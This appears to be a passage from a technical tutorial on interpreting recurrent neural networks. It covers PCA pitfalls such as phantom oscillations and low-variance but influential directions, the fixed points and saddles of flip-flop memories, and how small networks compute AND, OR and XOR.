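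Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, with eigenvalues 0.72, 0.08 and 0.01. The first two components hold 89% and 10% of the variance, and a plot of them shows the four trials at the corners of a rectangle. The sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, so replacing $v_1$ with $-v_1$ mirrors the plot without changing its meaning.

These eigenvalues are variances and are unrelated to the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. Shuffling the rows of the matrix does not change $C$, so the components contain no information about the order of the states. The plot shows that order only when a line joins the projected points in sequence. Fixed points found by numerical search can be added to the same plot after subtracting the same mean, even if the network never visited them.

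### What a readable plot has to state

The components depend on which trials went into the matrix. If only a few trials contain an oscillation, it contributes little variance and may not appear in the first components. Conditions can be compared only on shared axes, so researchers usually compute one set of components from all conditions and project each condition onto it. Averaging over trials before computing the components reduces noise but also cancels any oscillation whose phase differs from trial to trial.

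Scaling also affects what principal components show. Many researchers divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which gives quiet units the same weight as active ones. In the three-unit example, this raises unit 3's share of the variance from 1% to 33% and moves it from last place to second. *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing*, a study of recurrent networks with untrained recurrent weights, rescales each component separately to run from −1 to 1. In one setting, all eight plotted components flip between two values at every step. The rescaling makes this easy to see but hides how much smaller the later components are than the first.

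Noise lowers the share of variance that a plot retains. Suppose the task activity of 50 units lies in a plane and has a total variance of 0.8. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each recorded activity adds 0.01 to every eigenvalue, 0.5 in total, and the plane's share falls from 100% to 63% even though the computation is the same. Input pulses can raise that share. A pulse pushes the state along its input weights while it lasts, and this may be the largest movement of the trial. The first component may then mostly show the arrival of the pulse if the matrix includes those steps. Leaving them out makes the plot more likely to show what the network retains afterwards.

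*Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum* gives most of these details for its own plots. It describes scaling the firing rates, pooling three groups of simulated trials, stretching part of each trial to a common length, and smoothing the curves enough to remove about a quarter of their energy. Readers can judge from this description which features of the plots might come from the processing.

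### What the plot can settle

Projection can shorten the distance between two states but never lengthen it. If two conditions end 0.5 apart in a plot whose axes have not been rescaled, they are at least 0.5 apart in state space. Similarly, a state that moves in the plot also moves in state space, and a trajectory that does not close into a loop in the plot does not close in state space either. Plots are therefore good evidence that conditions separate, as when the eight memories of a 3-bit flip-flop appear at the corners of a cube. They also show roughly where trajectories settle and which ones might be loops.

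Two states at the same place in the plot may be far apart along the axes it leaves out. For example, if 50 units each have a variance of 0.2, the total variance is 10. A plot that keeps 95% of this leaves out 0.5, and two unrelated states that coincide in the plot will typically be about 1 apart in the missing directions. If two trajectories under the same constant input cross in the plot and then separate, they were in different states when they crossed, because the same state would have led to the same future. Such a crossing is a sign that the plot needs another axis.

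A slow spiral can look like a closed loop. If a Jacobian has an eigenvalue pair with modulus 0.9998 and a cycle of 33 steps, the radius shrinks by only 4% during a 200-step trial, about the thickness of the plotted line. After 10,000 steps, the oscillation has shrunk to 14% of its original size, whereas a limit cycle would have stayed the same size.

One way to check whether a trajectory closes into a loop is a recurrence plot, a grid with a mark wherever the states at two times lie within a chosen distance of each other. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (Sale, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to human movement. Diagonal lines indicate sequences that repeat, and vertical or horizontal lines indicate that the state lingers. For a simulated network, the distances can be computed from all 50 activities instead of the plotted components. A loop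 that closes only in projection then leaves no diagonals, but a slow spiral still does if it shrinks by less than the chosen distance per turn.

Plots also leave out what the network does not visit, which usually includes the saddles and repellers that help to organise its motion.

Readers learn even less from the components without the trajectories, because PCA uses only the covariance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, show three sets of points with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Measures that compare networks by their components alone have the same weakness.

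### Phantom oscillations

PCA can also produce oscillations from activity that contains none. Shinn (2023) named these in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording explain that they appear when signals are smooth in time or space, or when the same brief signal occurs with different shifts.

The case of shifted signals is easy to work out. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, consider neurons that all follow the same bell-shaped curve $z(t)$, each with its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. To a first approximation,

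$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t) .$$

Without the shifts, the population would move out and back along a single line. The shifts add a second direction, with the derivative $z'$ as its time course. When $z$ rises and falls once, $z'$ rises, falls below zero and returns, much like one cycle of a sine wave. For $z = e^{-t^2/2}$, the pair $(z, z')$ starts near $(0, 0)$, passes through $(0.61, 0.61)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.61, -0.61)$, and returns to $(0, 0)$. The plot shows a closed loop, although every neuron has only risen and fallen once. If the strengths are equal and the shifts have mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, the second component has only about 5% of the first one's variance in a long recording. Scaling the axes separately would still make the loop look round.

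Kobak and colleagues suspected this artefact in their own data from monkeys, where the second and third decision components resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. They had pooled neurons from different sessions, so the timing was bound to vary. In a simulated network all units share one clock, but they may still respond one after another. The loop is then real, because the state does return by a different route, but it is not evidence of a rhythm. Timing shifts between trials do not create a loop if all units shift together, because the state stays on the same line.

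Smoothness alone can have a similar effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed random walks, in which each step adds an independent random displacement and nothing repeats. When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the $k$-th component over $n$ steps follows

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{with a share } \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} \text{ of the variance}$$

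When a random walk has many steps and many dimensions, its projections onto the principal components approach cosines over time. The first component completes half a cycle and holds 61% of the variance, and the second completes a full cycle and holds 15%. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. A network of 50 units has far fewer dimensions, so only its first few components should come close to them.

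The sinusoids arise because a component's time course depends only on the distances between the states at different times. In a random walk, the expected distance between two states depends only on the number of steps between them. The time courses that best summarise such data are approximately sine and cosine waves. Because the data are smooth, the slow waves account for most of the variance.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, describe the usual signature as a separate frequency for each component, with more variance at lower frequencies. This and the derivations above suggest several comparisons:

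| Check | Phantom | Sustained oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | No repeating pattern | Many repeat with the same period |
| Frequencies | Different for each component | Typically shared by a pair of components, about a quarter of a cycle apart |
| Longer recording | The cycles stretch with the recording, or no new ones appear | More cycles of the same length |

For a simulated network, making a longer recording is the easiest check and probably the most informative. When the recording is extended from 200 to 400 steps, the cycle in a random walk's second component also lengthens from 200 to 400 steps, whereas the cycle of a 30 Hz oscillation stays at 33 steps. Checking the frequencies is less decisive, because a distorted cycle also produces components at multiples of its basic frequency.

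Brain recordings usually can't be extended in this way, so researchers compare them with artificial data. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* generated random data with the same covariance across time, neurons and conditions as the recordings. If a rotation is equally strong in such data, the covariance alone can explain it. Shuffling the time points is a much weaker control because it destroys the smoothness, so almost any smooth signal will differ from the shuffled data.

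Researchers can find it hard to agree on the right control. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts a long dispute over jPCA, a method that looks for planes in which neural activity rotates. Critics found that the original shuffling tests did not identify trivial rotations, and later work used more elaborate tests. Some researchers interpret the rotations as waves of activity passing through the tissue, which also make neurons respond one after another, much as in the example with shifted signals.

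An independent measurement can help when no control is fully convincing. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used PCA to follow how networks changed during training and found turning points in the plots. Random walks can also produce turning points, so the study treated them as meaningful only after finding a matching trend in the networks' error on unfamiliar inputs.

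### Variance is not influence

A component that is not an artefact may still contribute little to the output. Suppose the readout of the three-unit network has a weight of 5 on unit 3 and zero on the others. Trials A and D then give an output of 2, and trials B and C give 1. The only direction that affects the output accounts for 1% of the variance, and the two-component plot leaves it out.

Directions that the readout ignores at one moment can still affect it later. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied this with a linear network, $\dot x = -x + Wx + bu$, and an output $y = c \cdot x$. The network receives a brief pulse of random height and must output that height after a delay $\tau$. Nothing constrains the output before then. To measure influence, they push the state by a small amount $\varepsilon$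 along a direction $v$ at time $t$ and calculate the change in the output at time $\tau$:

$$\frac{\partial y(\tau)}{\partial \varepsilon} = v \cdot q(\tau - t), \qquad q(s) = e^{A^{T}s}c, \qquad A = W - I .$$

The vector $q(s)$ gives the sensitivity of the output to each unit when a time $s$ remains.

A chain of two units shows that a component with little variance can strongly affect the output. Unit 2 receives the pulse through a weight of 0.27 and drives unit 1 through a weight of 10, and the readout reads only unit 1. A pulse of height $z$ produces $x_2 = 0.27\,z\,e^{-t}$ and $x_1 = 2.7\,z\,t\,e^{-t}$, so the output after one unit of time is $z$, as required. If the pulse heights average zero, the first principal component lies within 6° of unit 1's axis and holds 99% of the variance, leaving 1% for the second. With one unit of time left, $q = (0.37, 3.7)$, so a push along the first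 component changes the output by 0.74 times the size of the push, and a push along the second changes it by 3.6 times. Deleting the second component just after the pulse would reduce the recalled value to 2% of its correct value.

Qian and Pehlevan searched for networks that solve the task with the lowest combined penalty on activity and weights. When the weight penalty dominated, the best solution had a rank-1 recurrent matrix, with input, memory and readout all along the same direction. As the activity penalty became dominant, the solutions came to resemble long amplifying chains with added feedback. Such a network keeps the stimulus small during the delay and amplifies it just in time for the readout. The directions with the most variance then differed from those with the most influence. The effective rank of the weights (the number of singular values above 0.01) grew roughly as a power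 of the relative penalty on activity. The activity stayed low-dimensional throughout because the strongly amplified signal along the readout accounted for most of the variance, so a PCA plot would have shown little sign of the high-rank weights.

This result depends on how much noise matters, because the amplification that makes a small signal useful also magnifies noise. Qian and Pehlevan prove that total squared activity multiplied by total squared sensitivity (the squared length of $q$, summed over time) is at least $\tau^2$, so a network cannot make both arbitrarily small. When they penalised sensitivity as well, the dimension of the activity grew with the rank of the weights, and the extra directions became visible in the variance.

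Ordinary training also tends not to produce the extreme case. In the linear network, gradient descent from small initial weights finds the aligned rank-1 solution, where the direction with the most variance is also the most influential. But the dissociation can also occur in nonlinear networks. Qian and Pehlevan trained such networks to reproduce a one-dimensional summary of activity in the motor cortex of mice that chose left or right after a delay. When activity was penalized strongly enough, pushing it along some low-variance directions outside the main task axes could reverse the network's choice.

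Removing components is another way to test their influence. Kitouni and colleagues kept only the first $k$ components at one layer of a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei, set the others to zero and passed the result through the remaining layers. A small number of components preserved most of the accuracy. In a recurrent network, the effect depends on when the component is removed. Deleting the second component of the two-unit chain just after the pulse ruins the recall, but deleting it at readout barely affects the recall.

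### Projection onto the readout

A trained network's readout weights can serve as axes instead of the principal components. Projecting the hidden state onto them gives the network's output, apart from a scale factor, so the projection shows what the readout receives at each moment. PCA shows where the activity varies most. For brain recordings, researchers have to estimate comparable axes from the task. Kobak and colleagues did this for 832 neurons in monkeys that compared two vibrations. Two axes, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, captured only 22–23% of the variance. The first six principal components captured 69%, but they mixed stimulus, decision and time.

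It helps to combine the two kinds of axis. In the three-unit example, a straight line separates trials A and D from B and C when the first component is plotted against the readout direction, but not when it is plotted against the second component. However, a readout axis does not show a memory that has not yet reached the output. Qian and Pehlevan therefore start with the readout vector $c$, include further axes from $W^{T}c$, $(W^{T})^2c$ and so on, and make them all orthogonal to one another. In a linear network that updates in steps, the output $k$ steps later depends only on the current activity along $(W^{T})^k c$, if no further input arrives. In a tanh network, this direction also depends on the slopes of the units at each step, so it changes with the trajectory.

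## Flip-flop memory: stable states separated by saddles

A linear network can't work reliably as a flip-flop. Its fixed points form either a single state, which can hold only one value, or a line or plane, along which every stray input shifts the memory. Separate attractors require a nonlinearity. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* describes the one-bit task as needing stable fixed points with a nonlinear boundary between them. A single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 is enough to produce two stable fixed points separated by such a boundary.

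### One bistable unit

In the notation of Sussillo and Barak, where $x$ is the summed input before the tanh, this unit obeys

$$\dot x = -x + 2\tanh(x) + I .$$

Without the external input $I$, the fixed points satisfy $x = 2\tanh(x)$, so they lie at 0 and about ±1.915. The derivative of $-x + 2\tanh(x)$, which is $-1 + 2(1 - \tanh^2 x)$, gives the rate at which a small displacement from a fixed point grows. At 0 the rate is +1, so a displacement grows 2.7-fold per unit of time. At ±1.915 the rate is −0.83, so a displacement shrinks to 43% of its size in the same time. The unit therefore has two memory states, and 0 is the boundary between their basins.

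An input adds $I$ to the rate of change everywhere. Suppose the unit is in its negative state. On that side of the boundary, the unit resists a positive input most strongly where the derivative is zero, which is at $\tanh^2 x = \tfrac12$, or $x = -0.881$. The rate of change there, without input, is $0.881 - 1.414 = -0.533$. A constant input must therefore exceed 0.533 to remove the negative attractor. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, derive the general threshold for a recurrent weight $m$ above 1:

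$$\sqrt{m(m-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{(m-1)/m} .$$

For a weight of 3, it is 1.30, so a larger weight makes the memory harder to disturb but also harder to change on purpose.

Exceeding the threshold is not enough, because the pulse must also last until $x$ has passed 0. Integrating the equation from −1.915 gives the minimum duration:

| Input | Time needed to reach 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never (the state stops at −1.10) |
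| 0.6 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 |

At an input of 0.6, the state spends about 7 of the 11.8 units of time between −1.2 and −0.6, because it still moves slowly near where the attractor vanished (the attractor's "ghost"). Once the unit has switched, a second positive pulse has no lasting effect. An input of 1 can raise $x$ from 1.915 to at most 2.99, which changes the unit's activity only from 0.96 to 0.995, and $x$ falls back when the pulse ends.

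### Three units and a cube

Three such units, each with its own input and no connections between them, make a 3-bit flip-flop. Each unit has three fixed points, so the network has $3^3 = 27$. They form a cube with a point at every corner, at the middle of every edge and face, and at the centre. Every unit at 0 contributes one unstable direction:

- The 8 corners have no unit at 0, so they are stable and hold the memories.
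- The 12 edge midpoints have one unstable direction, which leads to the two corners at the ends of the edge.
- The 6 face centres have two unstable directions.
- The centre has three.

The 24 single-bit transitions run along the cube's 12 edges, one in each direction. The centres of the faces and of the cube matter only when two or three bits change together, for instance when pulses on different lines overlap.

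The number of nonlinear units needed for this arrangement depends on the type of unit. Ceni and colleagues show that $k$ tanh units can have up to $3^k$ fixed points, $2^k$ of them stable, so three units are enough for the whole cube. In a piecewise-linear network, each linear region holds at most one isolated fixed point. Tamura and Tanaka's bound implies that such a network needs at least five ReLUs, which create up to 32 regions, to have all 27 points. This is only a lower bound, and a network with five may still fail to learn the task.

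### The fixed points of a trained network

Sussillo and Barak did not build a cube into their 1,000-unit network. The 26 fixed points that their search found compare with the ideal cube as follows (the 16 comes from subtracting the other counts from the total):

| Unstable directions | Ideal cube | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

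The eight stable points are the eight memories. When Sussillo and Barak started the network slightly to either side of a saddle along its unstable direction, it moved to a memory state, as it would from an edge midpoint of the ideal cube.

Networks trained by backpropagation arrange their memories in the same way. Huang and colleagues found the eight stable points at the corners of a cube in networks of 64 units. Jarne also found a cube in networks of 400 units, but its orientation in the plot varied between networks. The orientation probably means little, because the corners of a perfect cube have the same variance in every direction, so small irregularities determine which axes PCA selects.

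The trained network has at least four more one-direction saddles than the ideal cube, and Sussillo and Barak note that two memories can have more than one saddle between them. They call the extra ones "redundant" and contrast their network with ones designed to store eight patterns, which have no such saddles. A small network that Ceni and colleagues built by hand suggests where extra saddles can come from. It uses two units for one bit, with the recurrent weights

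$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 4 \\ -s & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $s$ between 0 and 2.15, this network has attractors near $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, a repeller at the origin and two saddles, one nearer to each attractor. The boundary between the two memories is a curve, which can contain both saddles and the repeller, whereas with one unit per bit it would be a single point. Two copies of this network store two bits and have $5 \times 5 = 25$ fixed points, including one with four unstable directions. The extra saddles in the 1,000-unit network, and its two points with four unstable directions, could therefore mean that each of its bits uses more than one dimension. Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for those two points, whose unstable trajectories appeared to connect three memories.

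The zeros in the table are weaker evidence. In the ideal cube, two of the three units stay at rest during a single-bit transition. The speed function is a sum of one term per unit, so a search that starts there never moves those two units. It would find the 8 corners and 12 edge midpoints but miss the other seven points. The searches in the trained network started from the same kind of transition, so they could easily have missed similar points.

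The list of 26 fixed points must be incomplete. The network has no bias terms and tanh is an odd function, so the origin is a fixed point and every other fixed point $x^*$ has a partner at $-x^*$, which makes the total odd. Tanh is also bounded, so every trajectory ends up in a bounded region. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem then implies that, if no eigenvalue is zero, fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The ideal cube satisfies this, with $8 + 6 = 14$ even points and $12 + 1 = 13$ odd ones. The trained network's list has $8 + 2 = 10$ even points and 16 odd ones, so at least seven even points are missing. They probably have little effect on single-bit switching, because the search covered those trajectories, but they could matter when pulses overlap.

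### Raising the pulse until the memory flips

To test whether the saddles matter for switching, Sussillo and Barak increased the pulse for the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) in small steps from 0 to its normal height of 1. After a weak pulse, the state returned to the old memory. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until a slightly stronger one moved it to the new memory. The plot included an axis along the input weights because the pulses push the state mostly outside the first three principal components.

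If the saddle lies on the boundary between the two basins, a state that a pulse leaves slightly off the boundary should first approach the saddle along the stable directions and then leave along the unstable one. For a growth rate $\lambda$ and an initial distance $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, the departure takes about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda$. In the single bistable unit, where $\lambda = 1$, a state released at 0.01 takes about 5 units of time to move away from the boundary, and one released at 0.0001 takes about 9. A pulse close to the threshold should therefore produce a noticeably late switch, which an experimenter can see in the output alone.

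The experiment covers one of the 24 transitions and does not show that the state passes near the saddle during a pulse of normal height. In the single unit, an input of 2 carries $x$ through 0 at a speed of 2, without slowing, because 0 is not a fixed point while the input is on. The saddle helps determine which pulses succeed, but a strong pulse can push the state across the boundary far from the saddle.

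### The shape of the boundary

A saddle with one unstable direction gives the position and slope of the boundary at one point, but in a network of $N$ units the boundary is a surface of $N - 1$ dimensions that can bend. Eisenmann and colleagues traced the boundary in a piecewise-linear network trained on a two-way choice and found that it had both flat and curved pieces.

Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, look for a function $\psi$ of the hidden state that is zero everywhere on the boundary. They require that along every trajectory

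$$\psi(x(t)) = \psi(x(0))\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0 .$$

Because $\psi$ grows exponentially along a trajectory unless it is zero, it must be zero at a saddle, where the state does not change. It must also be zero at every other state on the boundary, because those states flow into the saddle and their $\psi$ must approach zero. For the flow $\dot x = x - x^3$, which has attractors at ±1, one solution is $\psi = x/\sqrt{|1 - x^2|}$, which is zero at the boundary point 0 and infinite at the attractors. For larger systems there is usually no formula, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second network to approximate $\psi$.

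They tested this on a 64-unit network trained on the one-bit flip-flop. They drew many random curves between the two memories and ran the network from 100 points on each curve to find where it crossed the boundary. The zeros of $\psi$ agreed closely with these crossings. They then used $\psi$ to find the smallest push that would flip the memory, and it was smaller than the push needed in the direction of the other memory. Similarly, in a 3-unit gated network with two bits, a push towards the nearest part of the boundary changed the memory, but a push of the same size straight at the target memory did not. The distance between two memories is therefore a poor measure of how large a push they can withstand.

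A boundary may also contain no fixed point. Dabholkar and Barak constructed an oscillator that settles into a cycle at a radius of either 1 or 3. The boundary between these two cycles is an unstable cycle at radius 2, which a search for fixed points would miss.

### Excitable connections

Ceni and colleagues summarise a flip-flop as a graph in which the attractors are nodes and the possible transitions are arrows. There is an *excitable connection* from attractor $p_i$ to attractor $p_j$ if a sufficiently large push from $p_i$ can reach the basin of $p_j$. The size of the smallest such push is the connection's *excitability threshold*:

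$$\delta_{th}(p_i, p_j) = \text{distance from } p_i \text{ to the basin of } p_j .$$

In the ideal cube of three bistable units, the threshold is 1.915 for changing one bit, $1.915\sqrt2 = 2.71$ for two and $1.915\sqrt3 = 3.32$ for three.

A pulse pushes the state only in the direction set by its input weights, whereas noise can push it in any direction. Ceni and colleagues therefore define a second, input-driven threshold, based only on states that the task's inputs can reach from $p_i$. This threshold is at least $\delta_{th}$ and can be much larger.

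They illustrate this with a two-unit map for two bits, in which each unit has a recurrent weight of 3 and an input weight of 6, and each pulse lasts one step. Without coupling between the units, a pulse of −1 moves a unit at 0.995 to $\tanh(3 \times 0.995 - 6)$, or about −0.995, so it flips at once. A pulse of +1 moves it to $\tanh(9)$, or almost exactly 1, so the bit stays the same. Positive coupling between the units enlarges the basins of the two memories in which both bits have the same sign and shrinks the other two. In one such network, leaving a mixed-sign memory took a push of 0.49, entering one took 1.39, and flipping both bits by mistake, from one same-sign memory to the other, took 1.42. The last two values are very close, but the network made no errors because each pulse acts mainly on one unit.

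Ceni and colleagues then extracted such graphs from trained networks of 500 units. The task has 20 rules, one for each combination of four memories and five inputs (no pulse, or a positive or negative pulse on either line). Eight of them change the memory. In a network that performed well, all the fixed points lay close to a plane, but the pulses drove the state out of it, so a plot of the first two principal components would hide most of the switching. Three dimensions were enough to describe the jumps that pulses caused around each memory. The researchers placed a grid of starting states in this space, ran the network from each without input and recorded where it settled. The unwanted connections had clearly higher thresholds than those the task requires.

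The graph can also explain a specific error. One network had a mean squared error of only about $10^{-3}$, but around step 13,200 its output was visibly wrong. Its graph contained six attractors, two more than the task needs. The state had been near the attractor for (−1, −1), whose output was (−1.03, −1.07), when a pulse sent it into the basin of an extra attractor with an output of (−0.84, −0.40). The second output was 0.6 too high and would have stayed wrong without another pulse. The next pulses could still work properly because they could easily move the state from the extra attractors to the correct ones. Such an error raises the mean squared error, but the two extra memory states can't be identified from that number alone.

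Thresholds also affect resistance to noise. Ceni and colleagues compared two networks with nearly equal errors of about $10^{-4}$ and added increasing noise to their units. One broke down at a standard deviation of 0.08 and the other at 0.14. The less robust network had two unwanted connections, and its required connections out of some memories were much easier to trigger than those out of others. The more robust network had no detectable unwanted connections, and its required ones were about equally easy to trigger. Two networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the result makes sense because noise most often pushes the state across the nearest boundary.

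The grid limits what such a graph can show. For the 500-unit networks, the grid had 12 points along each side of length 18, so neighbouring points were about 1.6 apart. A narrower basin could fall between them. Ceni and colleagues acknowledge that a connection missing from the graph may be too small to detect.

Low thresholds can be useful because they let a network respond to weak inputs. *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ashwin and Postlethwaite, 2020) shows how to build a network for any chosen graph of states and transitions, with thresholds as small as the designer likes. With other parameter values, the transitions happen without any input or noise. A flip-flop needs thresholds smaller than the input pulses and larger than the noise.

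### Separate lines for set and reset

Jarne and Laje trained 50-unit networks on a one-bit flip-flop with separate lines for set and reset. The output is 1 when high and 0 when low, unlike in the ±1 task, and this changes what the network needs. Of the 20 networks that started from orthogonal recurrent weights, 95% learned the task, compared with 65% of those that started from ordinary random weights.

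The equations of Jarne and Laje have no bias terms, so every attractor has a mirror image on the other side of the origin. In the ±1 task, the mirror image of the high state can serve as the low state. In the set-reset task, the low output should be 0 but the mirror image gives −1, so the network needs another attractor whose activities cancel in the readout.

This attractor can also be a limit cycle. In one of the networks, the high output corresponded to a stable fixed point and the low output to a limit cycle, in which the units kept oscillating while the output stayed at zero. For example, three units that follow the same sine wave, each a third of a cycle after the last, always sum to zero. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, found that the low state can be either a fixed point or a sustained oscillation,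 and that the trained flip-flops varied greatly. A repeated pulse on the same line could disturb the activity slightly without changing the memory. Huang and colleagues showed that flip-flops can also work with no stable fixed points.

The network with the limit cycle also cannot return to its initial hidden state. Its output is low before the first pulse and low again after a set pulse and a reset pulse, but Jarne and Laje found that the hidden state was different. The output alone shows two states, but the hidden activity has at least three: the initial rest, the high state and the oscillating low state.

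The initial resting state, with all activities at zero, is probably not an attractor. Without noise or bias, the network stays there until a pulse arrives. But the Jacobian at zero equals the recurrent weight matrix, and training usually moves a few of its eigenvalues outside the unit circle, which makes the resting state unstable. A reset pulse then has almost no chance of returning the network to it. Disturbing the resting network very slightly and letting it run without a pulse would test this. If rest is unstable, the disturbance will grow until the network reaches one of its attractors, and the output will stay low only if that attractor is the low one.

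## Logic gates on pulses: AND, OR, XOR and NOT

A flip-flop has to respond to every new pulse, but a logic gate responds once and then holds its answer without further input. The network starts at rest, and pulses arrive on one input, both or neither. The pulses push the hidden state away from rest in a direction that depends on which inputs carry them. When they end, the state is in the basin of some attractor and moves towards it. The readout at that attractor is the answer. A gate therefore needs attractors with high and low readouts, and input weights that push the state into the right basins. Different input combinations can share an attractor. For example, an OR network can use the same one for all three combinations that contain a pulse.

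### AND and OR with one unit

The bistable flip-flop unit with a recurrent weight of 2 can also compute AND. Suppose it starts in its low state, $x = -1.915$, and each pulse adds 1 to its input for 2 units of time. A single pulse raises $x$ only to −0.72, which is below the boundary at 0, so $x$ falls back. Two simultaneous pulses add 2, so $x$ passes 0 after 1.2 units of time and settles in the high state. A constant term in the readout can turn the two final activities, ±0.96, into outputs of 0 and 1.

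The result depends on pulse length. A single pulse longer than 3.1 units of time also pushes $x$ across the boundary, which turns the AND gate into an OR gate. The 20 ms pulses of Jarne and Laje last 20 time constants, so the unit would need weaker input weights to handle them. With an input of 0.4 per pulse, one pulse never moves $x$ past −1.34, because 0.4 is below the unit's threshold of 0.533. Two pulses add up to 0.8, which moves $x$ across the boundary after 4.7 units of time.

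Trained networks without bias terms start at zero instead of in a low attractor. From there, the single unit is an OR gate. Without a pulse it stays at 0, which is a fixed point, and after any positive pulse it moves to 1.915. It can't compute AND from zero because the high state exists only when the recurrent weight is above 1, and then a single positive pulse is enough to reach it.

### Why XOR needs a second dimension

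No continuous-time network with a one-dimensional state and a linear readout can compute XOR. Suppose two copies of the network start in the same state, and the total input to one is never lower than the total input to the other. The copy with the higher input can't fall below the other, because the two states would first have to meet, and at that moment its rate of change would be at least as high. This remains true after the pulses, when both copies follow the same equation, so the final states keep the order of the total inputs.

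If a pulse on input 1 adds $a$ to the final state and a pulse on input 2 adds $b$, a linear readout of the total cannot compute XOR. When $a$ and $b are both positive, the total for one pulse lies between the totals for no pulse and two pulses. The readout for one pulse therefore also lies between the other two readouts, or equals one of them, whereas XOR requires it to be higher than both. When $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative, the totals for no pulse and two pulses, 0 and $a + b$, both lie between $b$ and $a$. XOR requires a high output for each single pulse, so the outputs for no pulse and two pulses must also be high, which is wrong for XOR. The remaining sign combinations are mirror images of these.

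With two bistable units the task becomes easy, because XOR is OR minus AND. Let both units start in the low state, and let each 2-unit pulse add 2 to the input of unit A and 1 to that of unit B:

| Pulses | Activity of A | Activity of B | $(A - B)/1.92$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| one | 0.96 | −0.96 | 1 |
| both | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

The same argument applies to a related task in *A ghost mechanism* (2025), in which a network receives two cues, each +1 or −1, separated by a delay, and must output 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The output has to be 1 for the highest and lowest total input and 0 in between, so one dimension is again not enough. A network with recurrent weights of rank two learned the task.

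The proof does not apply to maps. Suppose a discrete unit starts at zero, with a recurrent weight of −2, an input weight of 0.96 and pulses that last two steps. One pulse takes its state to 0.74 and then −0.48, while two pulses take it to 0.96 and then almost exactly 0. The state separates the XOR cases for a moment, but the unit can't hold the answer because its state changes sign at every step after a single pulse.

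### How often training succeeds

Jarne and Laje (2023), in *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks*, trained 50-unit networks on all four gates in 200 ms trials. For each task they used 20 networks with orthogonal initial recurrent weights and 20 with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. Each network had 20 passes through the training data. The table gives the share that had learned the task by then:

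| Task | Orthogonal start | Random normal start |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 85% | 65% |
| OR | 90% | 80% |
| XOR | 90% | 55% |
| NOT | 90% | 45% |
| Flip-flop | 95% | 65% |
| Oscillation after a pulse | 90% | 65% |
| Delayed copy of a pulse | 100% | 100% |

With 20 networks per cell, the AND figures correspond to 17 successes against 13, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.27$). The gaps for XOR (18 against 11, $p \approx 0.03$) and NOT (18 against 9, $p \approx 0.006$) are harder to attribute to chance. XOR succeeded about as often as AND from orthogonal starts, so the extra dimension it needs does not seem to be an obstacle in a network with 50 dimensions.

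Jarne and Laje suggest that the eigenvalues explain the advantage. An orthogonal matrix has all its eigenvalues on the unit circle, while those of the random normal matrix are scattered inside it. Training moves a few eigenvalues outside the circle, and those that start on it have less far to move. The networks counted as failures had not succeeded within 20 passes, and some might have done so with more training.

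### Two networks that compute AND

Jarne and Laje describe two AND networks in detail, numbers 14 and 04. Both give the correct outputs, but their hidden activity differs:

| Pulses | Output | Network 14 | Network 04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | low | zero activity | fixed point |
| input 1 only | low | fixed point | limit cycle |
| input 2 only | low | a different fixed point | a different limit cycle |
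| both | high | fixed point | fixed point |

In one place, the paper's text lists the no-pulse case of network 04 under high output, but the output should be low according to the paper's truth table.

Jarne and Laje call all four states of network 14 stable fixed points, but the zero-activity state can't be stable. The network's weight matrix has a real eigenvalue above 1, so small disturbances from that state grow. The plots come from noise-free trials, in which nothing pushes the network away from zero. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, a disturbance of 0.001 would grow to 0.1 in 48 steps. But Jarne and Laje report that noise only made the trajectories of the gate networks less clear, so the growth must either be slow compared with a 200-step trial or lead to a state whose output is also low.

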